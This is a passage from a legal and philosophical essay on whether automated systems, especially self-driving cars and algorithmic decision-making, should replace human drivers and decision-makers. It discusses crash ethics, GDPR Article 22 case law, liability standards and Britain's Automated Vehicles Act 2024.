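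It is also hard to lower everyone's risk equally with a rule that always spares the larger group. Suppose some crashes force a car to hit either five people or one, and everyone it hits dies. If the car chose at random, each of the six would have a 50% chance of dying. If it always spared the larger group, the average chance would fall to one in six, or about 17%, but a cyclist who always rides alone would go from a 50% chance of dying to certain death. If a person would be in the larger group in a share *q* of such crashes, her chance of dying in one under this rule is 1 − *q*. She therefore benefits, compared with a random choice, only if *q* is more than one half. The cyclist may still be much safer than she was among human drivers, but she has good reason to want a different program.

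A more promising distinction is between making the car less dangerous and directing its danger at somebody. Driving slowly past a school, leaving more room and braking early all reduce risk without choosing a victim. If a driver behind fails to stop and dies, the programmers didn't pick him, just as doctors don't pick the patient who reacts badly to a vaccine. If the car instead steers onto the pavement towards a man who was in no danger, to spare five people in the road, that is much closer to shooting down the aeroplane.

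On the court's broad understanding of what it means to use someone, a law that told cars to swerve into the man would violate his dignity too. The court found that the state would be using the aeroplane's passengers if it shot them down, since it would decide to end the lives of innocent people who couldn't get away. Some philosophers would say that the law doesn't use the man as a means, because the plan would work just as well if the pavement were empty. But shooting down the aeroplane would also have worked just as well if it had been empty.

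Von Ungern-Sternberg disagrees. She argues that a state may, but need not, require cars to minimise deaths. Such a rule would protect life, and it would spare people because they were in the larger group, not because of who they are. If a car can't avoid killing one of two people, she would have it choose at random, even if one is its own passenger and the other a pedestrian. She points out that societies already distribute the risk of death in advance, through vaccination, waiting lists for donor organs and, during the Vietnam War, the American draft lottery.

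These examples give von Ungern-Sternberg less support than she needs. A patient who doesn't get a kidney dies of his disease, not from a surgeon's attack. The military draft is a closer comparison because it sends men who were safe into danger, but it isn't intended to kill any of them. She concedes that judging the program by everyone's prospects does not, on its own, overcome a strict moral prohibition.

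She also suggests a simpler option: forbidding cars to leave their lane, or at least the road, in a deadly emergency. People could then predict where the danger was. A rule of braking hard and never steering at someone who was safe would probably satisfy most people who object to trading off lives. It would lead to some extra deaths, but very few, because such choices are so rare. If a fleet saved 20,000 lives a year without the rule and 19,980 with it, the case for replacing human drivers would hardly change, so the objection is mainly a reason to program the cars differently.

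The commission has another worry that does concern the loss of the human driver. It imagines a man on a hillside road who comes upon children playing and must either hit them or drive over the cliff. If he is driving, he decides whether to give up his own life, but if software is driving, somebody else has decided for him, and the state may have prescribed the "correct" answer.

In reality, a driver would have a fraction of a second and would probably react by reflex. Von Ungern-Sternberg adds that train and airline passengers don't make these decisions either. But they can refuse to board. People who are legally required to use an automated car can't refuse the rules it follows in a crash, so a legislature that imposes this requirement should publish those rules and defend them as its own.

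### Becoming part of the network

The commission objects to compulsion more broadly. Under its sixth rule, introducing automated driving may be morally required if it reduces harm, but a legal duty to use fully automated cars is "ethically questionable" if it means submitting to the demands of technology. People must not become a "mere network element". The rule also covers changes that leave people with no practical alternative, so a market where nobody sells or insures ordinary cars could violate it even without a ban.

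One reason the commission gives is that autonomy includes the freedom to make unreasonable choices and to leave a technology unused. It says that compulsory automation would severely restrict people's opportunities to develop, including their enjoyment of driving, and that a general gain in safety alone can't justify this. Von Ungern-Sternberg adds "(!)" when reporting that conclusion. The commission also fears that people will lose skills they could not easily recover, and that central control of all cars would allow total surveillance of road users.

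The commission conflates protecting people from themselves with protecting others from them. It compares a robot that forces a patient to take her medicine with a car that won't start until a tired driver has rested, and says that both people must keep the right to decide. But the patient mostly endangers herself by refusing, while the driver could kill other people. The commission is right that no ethical rule "always places safety before freedom", but no rule always places one person's freedom before another's safety either. Elsewhere it accepts that freedom and safety must be balanced, yet it never explains why a large enough gain in other people's safety couldn't outweigh a person's freedom to decide.

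Another reply is that traffic law already directs drivers closely. Von Ungern-Sternberg notes that most traffic rules specify precisely how a car may move, including its speed, direction, distance from other cars and right of way. She argues that software can follow the rules because they are so precise, but their precision also weakens the claim that software degrades the driver. Drivers who obey every rule have few decisions left to make about how the car moves. If the state may tell them to stop at a line, it is hard to see why having the car stop there for them would insult their dignity.

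Giving someone a rule is still different from removing her ability to break it. A father may speed to hospital with a child who can't breathe, and explain himself to a judge later. An automated car might prevent him from exceeding the limit, however good his reason. A legislature could deal with this case by requiring cars to call an ambulance or have an emergency setting, but it can't anticipate every good reason for breaking a rule.

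In the commission's own history of the lift, people feared that automatic lifts would fail when they were new. Today hardly anyone feels degraded by riding in one. The passenger still chooses the floor, and that choice seems to matter more than control of the motor. An automated car leaves her in much the same position if she chooses where and when to go. She would have much stronger grounds for saying she had become part of a network if a control centre could cancel her trip to relieve congestion, record everyone she visited or send her by a slower road for other people's convenience. A ban on human driving doesn't have to include any of these powers, so the objection is a reason to leave them out.

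### The right not to be judged by software alone

European law has protected people from certain automated decisions for decades. *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) traces the idea to a 1978 French law against decisions based solely on a computer's profile of someone's personality. Since 2018 the main rule has been Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

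The right has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she explicitly consents. Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, she can still put her case, contest the decision and have a human review it. Police and criminal courts come under a separate directive with a similar rule, so Article 22 would cover a decision about a loan but usually not one about bail.

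The word "solely" matters because a bank could have an employee click "approve" or "refuse" after reading the software's score, and then claim that a person had decided. Chesterman doubts that involving a person in every decision would help much, because routine involvement soon turns into rubber-stamping.

The EU's highest court dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, supplied a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it told her only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it had only provided information and that the bank had made the decision.

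The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. SCHUFA's view would have left the applicant without effective protection, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, would not have counted as making a decision. Under the ruling, what matters is who determines the outcome in practice, so it is much harder to satisfy Article 22 with an employee who always agrees with the computer.

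In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court said that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh the agency's interest against hers.

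Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in February 2026, lets companies use software to make most significant decisions about people without relying on one of the three exceptions. A company must still tell people about the decision, let them respond and provide a human review if they ask. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved, so rubber-stamping doesn't remove these protections.

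In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a smaller change, which would let a company use the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the same decision. The proposal has no legal effect until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it, whereas the British rules already apply.

The British change largely turns a right to a human decision into a right to human review. The difference is small for many people, because they would rather have an instant answer and complain if it is wrong. It is larger for someone who loses a flat while waiting for the review, and larger still for someone who waits in jail.

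### What a human judge can offer

Data protection law sets out when people can demand a human decision-maker, but not why they should want one if the software makes fewer mistakes. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2023) thinks people who discuss replacing judges focus too much on whether the decisions are correct. He stresses the explainability, answerability and reciprocity of the process.

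An explanation lets a defendant challenge the decision or learn what he could do differently. It has to give the reasons that led to the result, not just a plausible account written afterwards. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) warns that chatbots can produce something that looks like reasoning about any decision. It argues that in many cases the state owes people both the reasons and a human being who works them out in response to their arguments.

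Answerability requires someone who can defend the decision. An official who buys bail software can defend the choice of software, but probably not the decision to jail a particular man. A judge can defend that decision herself. The man can ask her why she discounted his new job, and a higher court can rule that she was wrong to.

Reciprocity concerns the relation between judge and defendant. The judge is a citizen who lives under the same law and could one day be a defendant herself. She can recognise what a month in jail would mean for him because she could also lose a month of her life that way, which software cannot.

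Tasioulas opens his article with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about enslaved doctors who treated other slaves. They rush from patient to patient, prescribing without explaining the disease or listening to anyone's account of it. A free doctor, by contrast, talks with his patient and prescribes nothing until he has persuaded him. Even if both doctors prescribed the same medicine, the free doctor would have treated his patient with more respect.

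Real courts often resemble the first doctor. In some American courts a bail hearing lasts only a few minutes, and a judge who has decided on a hunch can find respectable reasons for the decision afterwards. A human judge makes the three values possible but doesn't guarantee them. Tasioulas doesn't claim that these values rule out machine judges in every setting. However, Stern (2024), an appeal judge in New South Wales, writes in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm* that most jurisdictions seem to believe AI should not replace judicial decisions, at least for now.

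### A right to a good machine

The American law professor Aziz Huq argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that there is no general case for such a right. He found that none of four possible grounds justified it: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for individual treatment, and harmful effects on others. He would usually prefer people to have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court.

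A risk score is calibrated if its percentages are right on average. Of all the defendants with a score of 20%, about 20% should miss their court date:

*P*(misses court | score = *s*) = *s*

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If 15% of all defendants miss court, a program that gives everyone a score of 15% is perfectly calibrated but useless. Huq wants his proposed right to cover due process, privacy and discrimination as well, so it has to require more than calibration. At a minimum, the program should distinguish risky defendants from safe ones and be about as reliable for one racial group as for another.

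Even an excellent risk score leaves some people with a complaint. If a court jails 100 defendants who each have a 40% risk of failing to return, about 60 of them would have come back. Each of those 60 can object that he was jailed because of an accurate estimate for the group, although he would have returned. Huq's best reply is that judges also predict, based on their memory of people who seemed similar, and the New York bail study suggests that they do so less accurately. A defendant who asks for a human judge may therefore be asking for a higher chance of being jailed by mistake.

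Someone can benefit from a human review even if people are no more accurate than the machine. Suppose software refuses loans to 200 people, 50 of whom would have repaid. All 200 ask for a review, and an employee approves 30 of the 50 good borrowers and 30 of the 150 bad ones. The employee is right about 150 of the 200, as many as the software was. Yet 30 people now have loans they deserved, and those refused again are no worse off than before the review.

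The employee's mistakes cost the bank money on the other 30 loans, but it can spread that loss over all its customers. If a judge reviewed bail decisions in the same way, some of the harm from her mistakes would fall on people whom released defendants went on to hurt. A right to human review is therefore easier to defend for credit than for bail if we consider only outcomes, but the reverse is true if we consider what is at stake for the person, because losing your liberty is much worse than losing a loan.

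The best arrangement may combine the two rights by giving a defendant both the more accurate prediction and a judge who has to hear him, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. This works only if she overrides the software for reasons its prediction couldn't have reflected, such as a mistake in his file or a sick child at home. If she substitutes her own guess about his risk, he gets a hearing but a worse decision.

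### When the state decides

Chesterman offers a reason for treating public decisions differently even when they are accurate. He separates three worries about machines that act without human input. With self-driving cars, the worry is mainly about managing risk, which lawmakers can address by adapting safety and liability rules. With autonomous weapons, it is whether a machine may ever decide to kill. When a public authority hands its power to an algorithm, the worry is whether the decision is legitimate, meaning the authority had the right to make it that way.

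A private company may hire a man because it likes his name, Chesterman says, but his name must not affect whether he gets a state benefit. The company is using its own money, within limits set by law, whereas the official who decides on the benefit is using public power for purposes the law lays down. An algorithm that found a real statistical link between names and fraud might be accurate, but it would still be using information the official had no right to consider.

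Australia's "Robo-debt" scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had received too much welfare and sent them demands for repayment. The scheme was inaccurate, but its more basic fault was that the state was demanding money on a basis the law didn't allow. The law required officials to assess income for each fortnight, but the software often just averaged it over the year. A woman who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits honestly for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while claiming. Chesterman reports that about one in five people who received a debt notice should not have. Recipients then had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years before.

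Legislatures can sometimes supply the missing authority. In 2018 a British tax tribunal considered a notice that a computer had issued without naming any official. The law allowed "an officer of the Board" to issue such notices, and the judge decided that this meant a "flesh and blood" officer. Two years later Parliament allowed the tax authority to do by computer what its officers could do, and applied the change to past notices too.

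That seems a good solution for a reminder to file a tax return, but a less convincing one for a prison sentence. Parliament can make it lawful for a computer to sentence people, but a prisoner could still ask why nobody was willing to look at his case and take responsibility for locking him up. Chesterman compares the problem with hiring private armies, where governments have concluded that some functions are "inherently governmental" and must stay with the state. Deciding to punish someone is a strong candidate for a function that must stay with people.

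### Judging people on the road

None of this gives a pedestrian much reason to want a human driver, because a car that brakes for her isn't judging her. She needs the car to stop, not a chance to put her case, and no reviewer could act in the half second before an impact anyway. If the car fails to stop, the company and an independent investigator can explain why to her afterwards.

Programming a car to value a pedestrian's life by her age or health passes judgment on her and denies that she is anyone's equal. The German commission forbids this, and von Ungern-Sternberg thinks states have a duty to outlaw it. The car may still need to recognise that she is a child, since children are more likely to run into the road. Using her age to predict where she will go protects her without putting a value on her life.

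Medicine contains both kinds of decision. Finding a tumour on a scan is like spotting a cyclist, and a patient has little reason to insist that a person do it if software does it better. Deciding whether she or somebody else should get the only available liver means comparing their claims, and she can reasonably want someone to explain the decision to her.

A ban on human driving would also lead to new judgments about people, even if the driving itself involved none. If automated cars couldn't handle a farmer's road, an official would have to decide whether to exempt him. A robotaxi company might close a passenger's account after its software flagged her for damaging a seat, and under a ban she couldn't drive herself instead.

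Article 22 may already cover decisions like that one. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber because humans had played little more than a symbolic role in dismissing drivers whom its software suspected of fraud. A passenger who could no longer get to work would have a similar complaint, and a legislature that took away her right to drive should make sure a person hears it.

Von Ungern-Sternberg explains that German authorities have discretion over whether to impose a speeding fine, so a public servant has to decide each case individually. Germany could therefore let software drive cars and still require a person to decide whether to fine a speeding driver.

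## Checking the change against the structure of law

A legal system that lets software drive but requires a person to fine a speeding driver treats people and machines differently, regardless of which makes fewer mistakes. Eidenmüller thinks that Western law makes this distinction throughout, and that a society that abandons it will gradually push people out of everyday activities.

### Eidenmüller's argument

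He made the argument in a 2018 post for the University of Oxford's *Law and Autonomous Systems Series* and extended it in an essay the following year. It goes roughly like this:

1. Every society's law rests on some moral outlook, its deep normative structure, which settles questions that safety data can't.
2. If that outlook is purely welfarist, the law should admit machines once they are marginally safer than people, and should then hold people to the machines' standard.
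3. People can't meet a superhuman standard, so the law would gradually shut them out of activities such as driving or "just going out for a walk".
4. Western law isn't purely welfarist. It treats persons and machines as different in kind, gives people rights that don't depend on total welfare, and cares to some extent about who gets the benefits.
5. Such a legal system may therefore demand much more safety from machines than from people, and may judge people's mistakes more leniently.

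Eidenmüller admits that new technology already raises the standard of care, the level of caution below which conduct is legally negligent. When better equipment becomes available, courts expect doctors to use it. Treatment then costs more, so fewer doctors treat fewer patients, but treat them better. He accepts this as long as the effect on what people do is limited, but objects once the standard requires abilities that nobody has.

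In his summary of the later essay for the University of Oxford, Eidenmüller goes further and suggests that societies should consider *relaxing* the standards for people as machines improve. He argues that if a taxi driver and a competing taxi's software must meet the same standard, the driver will fall short more often and pay more compensation, so he will have to charge higher fares than his competitor. Eidenmüller sees a "slippery slope" for societies that combine humanistic values with free markets, because the language of welfare economics suits new technology so well that its use tends to exceed every limit.

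### Whether a difference in kind can justify deaths

Suppose automated cars would cut American road deaths by 20% if they replaced all human driving, and a legislature keeps them out until they can cut deaths by 80%. At the 2025 death rate, each year of waiting would mean about 7,300 more deaths. Eidenmüller would allow the delay because we can't avoid other people but can choose whether to admit machines.

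That is true of people, but a state does decide to admit them as drivers, since it builds the roads, issues the licences and could stop issuing them. If a decision to admit something dangerous needs a special justification, both decisions need one.

The difference between persons and machines also doesn't determine which person to protect. A pedestrian is as much a person as the human driver who might kill her during the years of waiting. She can accept that a car has no rights and still ask why she should face more danger so that other people can keep driving. Eidenmüller could answer that societies often accept some deaths for the sake of freedom, as when they set speed limits. But that answer relies on the value of the driver's freedom, which we have to weigh against the pedestrian's safety, as we did when comparing their rights.

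Eidenmüller says that demanding more from machines is "completely rational and consistent". This involves no contradiction, but a legislature could consistently demand 10% more safety or 1,000% more, and he doesn't say how much is enough. He adds that the limits on welfarist aims are stronger in some jurisdictions than in others. A legislator who accepted his whole argument still wouldn't know whether to allow the car that is 20% safer.

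The difference in kind is more convincing as a reason to blame people and machines differently. A driver who brakes as fast as a person can has done all we can fairly ask of him. If a car brakes more slowly than it could have, we can ask its designer why she made it that way. So a legislature could expect faster braking from the machine without being willing to let more people die.

The argument's other weakness is that it infers what the law should do from what Western law assumes. Legal systems have had bad basic commitments, and some classed enslaved people as things for centuries. In *Law by Algorithm*, Eidenmüller and Wagner (2021) themselves give a milder example. They describe legal systems around the world as centred on humans, and consider it a problem that the law has therefore largely ignored animals, the environment and future generations.

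Western law's commitments also conflict with one another. Eidenmüller acknowledges that welfare economics already appears in legal doctrine on risk and responsibility, so someone who wants to replace human drivers can claim to be following existing law too. Politicians and companies can choose whichever commitment suits them. Blaszczyk (2025) warns in *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* that sophisticated businesses and politicians easily co-opt humanist rhetoric. For example, a carmaker that advertises "Sheer Driving Pleasure", a slogan Eidenmüller cites, would have an interest in persuading us that driving is part of being human.

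An accurate description of the law is still useful to a legislature. Much of contract, property and criminal law assumes that only persons can owe duties, so a change that blurs the distinction between persons and things could affect areas of law unrelated to driving. That is a good reason to look for those effects before making the change, but it doesn't prove that the current distinction is right.

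### One crash under two standards

Ryan Abbott, a law professor, has proposed almost exactly what Eidenmüller fears. In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) argues that once computers are safer than people and practical to use, courts should ask what a computer would have done instead of what a reasonable person would have done. Abbott (2020) extends the idea in his later book, *The Reasonable Robot*, arguing that the law shouldn't discriminate between AI and human behaviour.

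In Abbott's example, a man is driving at 40 mph on a dry road when a child runs out 150 feet ahead and he hits her. Software driving the same car would have stopped in about 100 feet. Suppose the car brakes at 0.7 *g*. It then needs 76 feet to stop from 40 mph, plus 59 feet for each second before the brakes come on. To stop in 100 feet, the software must brake within about 0.4 seconds. A man who takes 1.5 seconds to brake needs 164 feet, so he hits the child at about 17 mph.

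Under the reasonable-person test, a jury asks whether an ordinary careful driver would have avoided the child. The man would have stopped in time if he had reacted within 1.25 seconds, or if he had been going 37 mph. So the family's lawyer will ask whether he was watching the road and whether 40 mph was too fast for that street. If he was attentive and his speed was sensible, he wasn't negligent, and the family's negligence claim fails.

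Under the computer test, the family only has to show that the software would have stopped 50 feet short of the child. The man is liable even if no human driver could have done better. Abbott thinks this test is more objective because engineers can measure how a computer behaves, while jurors have to imagine a reasonable person.

The test would be harder to apply if the child ran out 90 feet ahead. The computer would have hit her at about 14 mph, while the man would have hit her at nearly 40. If the court asked only whether the computer would have avoided her, he would escape liability, although the computer would probably have spared her the worst injuries. To reach a sensible result, the court would have to estimate how badly she would have been hurt at 14 mph and make him pay for the harm beyond that.

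Abbott answers the charge of unfairness by pointing out that courts already hold some people to standards they can't meet. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court refused to lower the standard for a defendant of below-average intelligence. In *Roberts v. Ring* (1919), a Minnesota court held a 77-year-old man with poor sight and hearing liable for running over a seven-year-old boy, because a reasonable driver could have stopped. Abbott argues that judging people against a computer would likewise hold everyone to a standard they can't meet.

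But most people could meet the standard in those cases, and the old man could learn from it that he shouldn't drive if he couldn't see well enough to stop. No human driver could meet Abbott's standard, so everyone would learn from it that they shouldn't drive. That looks much more like a rule against driving than a rule about how to drive.

Abbott also argues that a victim doesn't care whether a person or a computer ran her over, and that it would be unfair to deny her compensation for an injury that a computer would have prevented. This is a good argument for compensating her, but a legislature can do that without calling the driver negligent for failing to react like a machine. In Germany, the keeper of the car already has to compensate her without proof of fault.

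### Why Abbott wants the machine's standard

Abbott's underlying aim is to prevent accidents. He illustrates it with two cars that each travel ten billion miles, one driven by a human who kills one person per 100 million miles and the other by a computer that kills one per billion. Together they kill 110 people. Making the computer ten times safer would reduce the total to 101, while replacing the human driver with the existing computer would reduce it to 20. Abbott concludes that the law should sometimes prioritize replacing people over improving machines.

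For the same reason, once a manufacturer had shown that its software was safer on average than a person, he would hold it liable for the software's mistakes only when the car drove negligently. Courts would judge negligence by comparing the car with a reasonable person at first, and later with other computers. The manufacturer would keep this protection even if its software were unusually bad at avoiding white cars, as long as there were fewer collisions overall. This rule is purely welfarist, and the owners of white cars would have the same complaint as pedestrians whom a safer fleet puts in more danger.

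Abbott limits the computer standard. It would not apply if no suitable computer existed, if the defendant couldn't get one, if it was prohibitively expensive, or if another important interest prevented its use, such as a regulation requiring a human operator. He rejects a simpler rule under which a reasonable person would always use the machine when it is safer overall. That rule would penalise people for driving even in conditions where they drive better than the machine. For example, a self-driving car might be ten times safer than a person in general but only half as safe on ice.

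| Crash | Reasonable person | Reasonable computer | Reasonable person would have used the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver hits a child who ran out 150 feet ahead | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| Careful driver skids on ice where the computer would also have crashed | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Attentive driver hits the child, but an automated car would have cost $1 million | Not liable | Not liable | Probably not liable |

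These limits undermine Eidenmüller's most alarming example. A machine can't take a walk for someone, so Abbott's rule wouldn't make anyone liable merely for walking. The rule could affect walkers indirectly if a cheap device warned people about traffic and courts came to expect everyone to wear one. People could still go for walks, although they might resent having to wear the device.

### How insurance and lawsuits could remove drivers

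The driver in the earlier example causes $1,000 of harm a year but pays only for the half caused by his carelessness. Insuring him still costs at least $300 a year more than insuring a machine that is five times safer and so causes $200 of harm.

Under Abbott's two rules, the human driver's insurer pays for the harm the computer would have avoided. If the driver causes $1,000 of harm and the computer would have avoided four-fifths of it, the insurer pays $800. The manufacturer pays only for the computer's negligent mistakes, say $100. The gap between the two payments grows to $700, although neither the human nor the computer has become more or less dangerous.

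Abbott expects insurance for human driving to become "prohibitively expensive" compared with insurance for automated cars. An extra $300 a year wouldn't stop many people from driving, but the increase could be far higher. NHTSA estimates all the harm from American crashes at about $5,800 per licensed driver. Some of that is injuries drivers cause themselves, which liability insurance wouldn't cover. But if courts made drivers pay for even half of the total, the average premium would have to rise to nearly $3,000.

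Premiums could rise again as people switched. If the remaining drivers were more reckless on average, and insurers couldn't easily tell which ones were careful, careful drivers would pay partly for the accidents of the others. Some might stop driving for that reason, which would make the remaining group even more reckless on average. Insurers could slow this process by recording how each person drives.

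A welfarist may see nothing wrong with these premiums, because they make drivers pay for the harm they cause. But Eidenmüller is still right to be concerned about distribution, because a rich enthusiast could pay and keep driving while someone on an ordinary wage would have to stop. Abbott's exception for expensive machines protects a nurse who can't afford an automated car, but it would protect fewer people as the cars got cheaper.

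Sparrow and Howard predict two kinds of lawsuit, one against the driver and one against the manufacturer, that could have a similar effect even if no court adopted Abbott's standard. If someone switches off a car's automated system and then hits a cyclist, the cyclist can argue that choosing to drive was itself negligent. The driver would have a good defence if he took over because the software was handling roadworks badly, but a much weaker one if he did so out of boredom.

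The cyclist can also sue the manufacturer for letting the driver take over. She would argue that the company could have sold the same car without a steering wheel, and that this safer design would have prevented her injury. The company could reply that the law requires a reasonably safe car, not the safest possible one, and that some owners need to drive on roads the software can't handle. If the company lost, the effect would be far greater than if one driver lost, because the company might remove the steering wheel from every car it made.

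Courts sometimes require precautions before they become customary. Abbott cites *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Supreme Court of Washington held that eye doctors couldn't excuse their failure to test a patient for glaucoma by showing that they had followed their profession's normal practice. The test was cheap and harmless. Giving up driving is a much greater burden, so the case only weakly supports a general duty to let the car drive. But it shows that judges can change what everyone has to do by deciding one patient's claim.

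A legislature that is content to let people drive must therefore act. It may have to state by statute that choosing to drive isn't negligent in itself, and that a car isn't defective merely because a person can steer it.

### Rules that nobody can break

In the 1960s, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described law as the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules. Someone who makes rules for people assumes that they can understand the rules, think about them and change their behaviour. Fuller derived eight requirements from this assumption. Laws must be general, public, clear, consistent with one another, possible to obey and fairly stable. They must not apply to past conduct, and officials must enforce them as written.

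In *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, Lucy (2024) explains the point about possibility by imagining that he orders the trees in his garden to drop their leaves on 14 October. The order is silly because trees can't understand or obey it, and a law that ordered people to brake within 0.4 seconds would be almost as silly.

Abbott could reply that his standard doesn't order anyone to do the impossible. Under it, people who drive will have to pay for certain injuries, and they can comply by paying or by letting the machine drive. Fuller's requirement is therefore not a decisive objection to using the computer standard to distribute costs, but it is a much stronger objection to using it in criminal law, where a court would condemn the driver for failing to do something impossible.

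The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword worries about a different change, in which the state makes an act impossible instead of giving people a rule against it. He calls this technological management. The state can design a product or place so that people can't do what a rule would have forbidden, or automate a process so that people are no longer involved. Banning human driving would do both if automated cars couldn't speed.

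Lucy compares two ways of slowing traffic. A legal regulator announces a speed limit, sets a penalty and punishes people who break the limit. A technological manager makes cars that can't exceed it. The second method may prevent more deaths, save the cost of court cases and spare everyone a lot of trouble. But drivers no longer need to know the limit, understand the reason for it or decide to respect it.

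Brownsword fears that people who can't do wrong will have fewer chances to do right for good reasons, but he doesn't conclude that we should destroy smart machines. He would have national commissions work out which uses of them each society accepts, and international agencies watch for damage to the conditions on which all human action depends.

The opportunity to do wrong seems hard to defend in the case of driving. A driver who slows down near a school because she cares about the children acts better than a machine does, but the children have no reason to accept more danger so that she can show her concern, which she can do in many other ways. A stronger worry is that rules nobody can break will go unchallenged. When a driver contests a speeding fine, a judge may find that the sign was missing or the limit unlawful. If a software map gives a limit that is too low, the car drives slowly,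 and there may be no fine to contest and no hearing. A legislature could address this worry by giving people somewhere to dispute the rules that cars follow.

Lucy argues more generally that moving from legal rules to technological management would reduce human agency. By agency he means being aware of the world, engaging with it thoughtfully and having some control over how one does so. He imagines a society that replaces much of its private law with technology, including self-executing contracts, electronic boundaries around property and infallible cars. People there would make fewer decisions about keeping promises or taking care.

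He accepts the objection that people could use the time they saved to make better decisions about other things, but he doubts that they will, because technology companies have so far shown little respect for their users' agency or privacy. This may be a good reason to distrust the companies, but it is weak evidence about automated cars. A blind man who can visit a friend without asking anyone for a lift has gained the kind of control Lucy values. His gain could easily matter more than a commuter's loss of control over her brakes.

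Lucy also considers whether the machines' own agency could make up for what people lose. He accepts that a self-driving car may count as an agent in his undemanding sense, since it observes the world and acts on it. But he argues that people and animals have value in themselves, whereas machines are valuable only for what they do for us. So moving decisions from people to machines isn't morally neutral, even if the total number of decisions stays the same. Unlike Eidenmüller's argument, this gives a reason why the difference between people and machines matters. It doesn't settle how much agency we should give up for a given gain in safety.

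### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is a good test of these ideas because the British Parliament had to decide what to require of the machine and whom the law should address when the machine is driving. The Act lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road.

A minister must write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the roads should be safer with the cars than without them. The first aim comes from the ordinary law on careless driving, which judges people by what we would expect of a competent and careful driver. Abbott's proposal to judge people by the machine's standard would reverse Parliament's approach.

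This looks like a compromise between Eidenmüller's two kinds of legal system. Parliament required the machine to be more than a small improvement on the average driver, and it did not change the standard for human drivers. But a welfarist could endorse the second aim, and if people travelled much more, a fleet could meet the first aim and still fail the second.

Parliament divided the human driver's responsibilities among several people and companies:

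- **The authorised self-driving entity** is the company, often the manufacturer or software developer, that answers for how the car drives. It must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations.
- **The licensed operator** oversees journeys for which nobody in the car is ready to drive, as in a robotaxi.
- **The user-in-charge** is a person who sits where she could take control while the car drives itself.

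The user-in-charge has immunity from prosecution for how the car drives. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, she commits no offence. She must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for things such as insurance. If the car signals her to take over, she must do so within a set time, after which she loses her immunity.

Suppose a British car is driving itself when the child runs out 150 feet ahead, and it hits her because its software took 1.5 seconds to react. The user-in-charge has committed no driving offence. Under a separate law from 2018, the car's insurer compensates the child and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The regulator can investigate whether the car still meets the conditions of its authorisation, and if it doesn't, fine the company or suspend the authorisation. The company has committed a crime if it hid safety information from the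 regulator, and a more serious one if the child dies.

If the user had been driving the car herself, a court would ask whether her driving fell below that of a competent and careful driver, not whether the software would have stopped. Eidenmüller's slippery slope therefore isn't in the Act, although judges who got used to better driving could still come to expect more of people.

Parliament also followed Fuller's basic idea by imposing duties on companies, whose managers can understand the rules and change the software. Forbidding the car to speed would have been pointless, because a car can't consider a law or fear a fine, and punishing a user who wasn't driving would have been unfair. The weak point is the car's request that the user take over, which brings back the handover problem.

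Most of these arrangements aren't yet in effect. The Act became law in May 2024. In June 2025 the government moved its planned driverless taxi and bus pilots forward to spring 2026, but it still aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, private users would still have no immunity in late 2026. The government also had to settle the statement of safety principles, on which it asked for evidence in 2025. Until it decides how to measure a careful and competent driver, nobody can say how demanding the test will be.

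### When every step is justified

The British Act doesn't stop anyone from driving. But an insurer could later double the price of covering human drivers, a court could find a manufacturer liable for fitting a steering wheel, and carmakers could stop fitting steering wheels. A city could then redesign its junctions for cars that communicate with one another. Each decision might be reasonable, and together they could end human driving without any legislature voting to do so.

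The same thing could happen across many activities. Suppose a society considers handing ten activities to machines, one at a time, and each transfer brings 10 units of benefit. The first does only 1 unit of harm, because people still do everything else for themselves. The second does 3, the third 5 and so on, because each transfer leaves people with fewer skills and less influence. A legislature that counts these harms correctly stops after five transfers, when the total benefit is 50 and the total harm is 25. A legislature that judges every transfer as if it were the first expects a net benefit of 9 each time, so it approves all ten and ends up with a total benefit of 100 and a total harm of 100.

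Both legislatures decide one step at a time, but the second goes wrong because it ignores what the earlier steps took away. So someone who accepts the case for banning human driving need not accept the next proposal just because its safety figures are equally good.

The example assumes that each loss makes the next one worse, which isn't always true. People who have never driven may not miss it, and hardly anyone regrets that telephone operators no longer connect calls. The assumption is more plausible where one activity protects another. For example, if people no longer practise medicine, they may become less able to notice mistakes made by the machines that replaced them.

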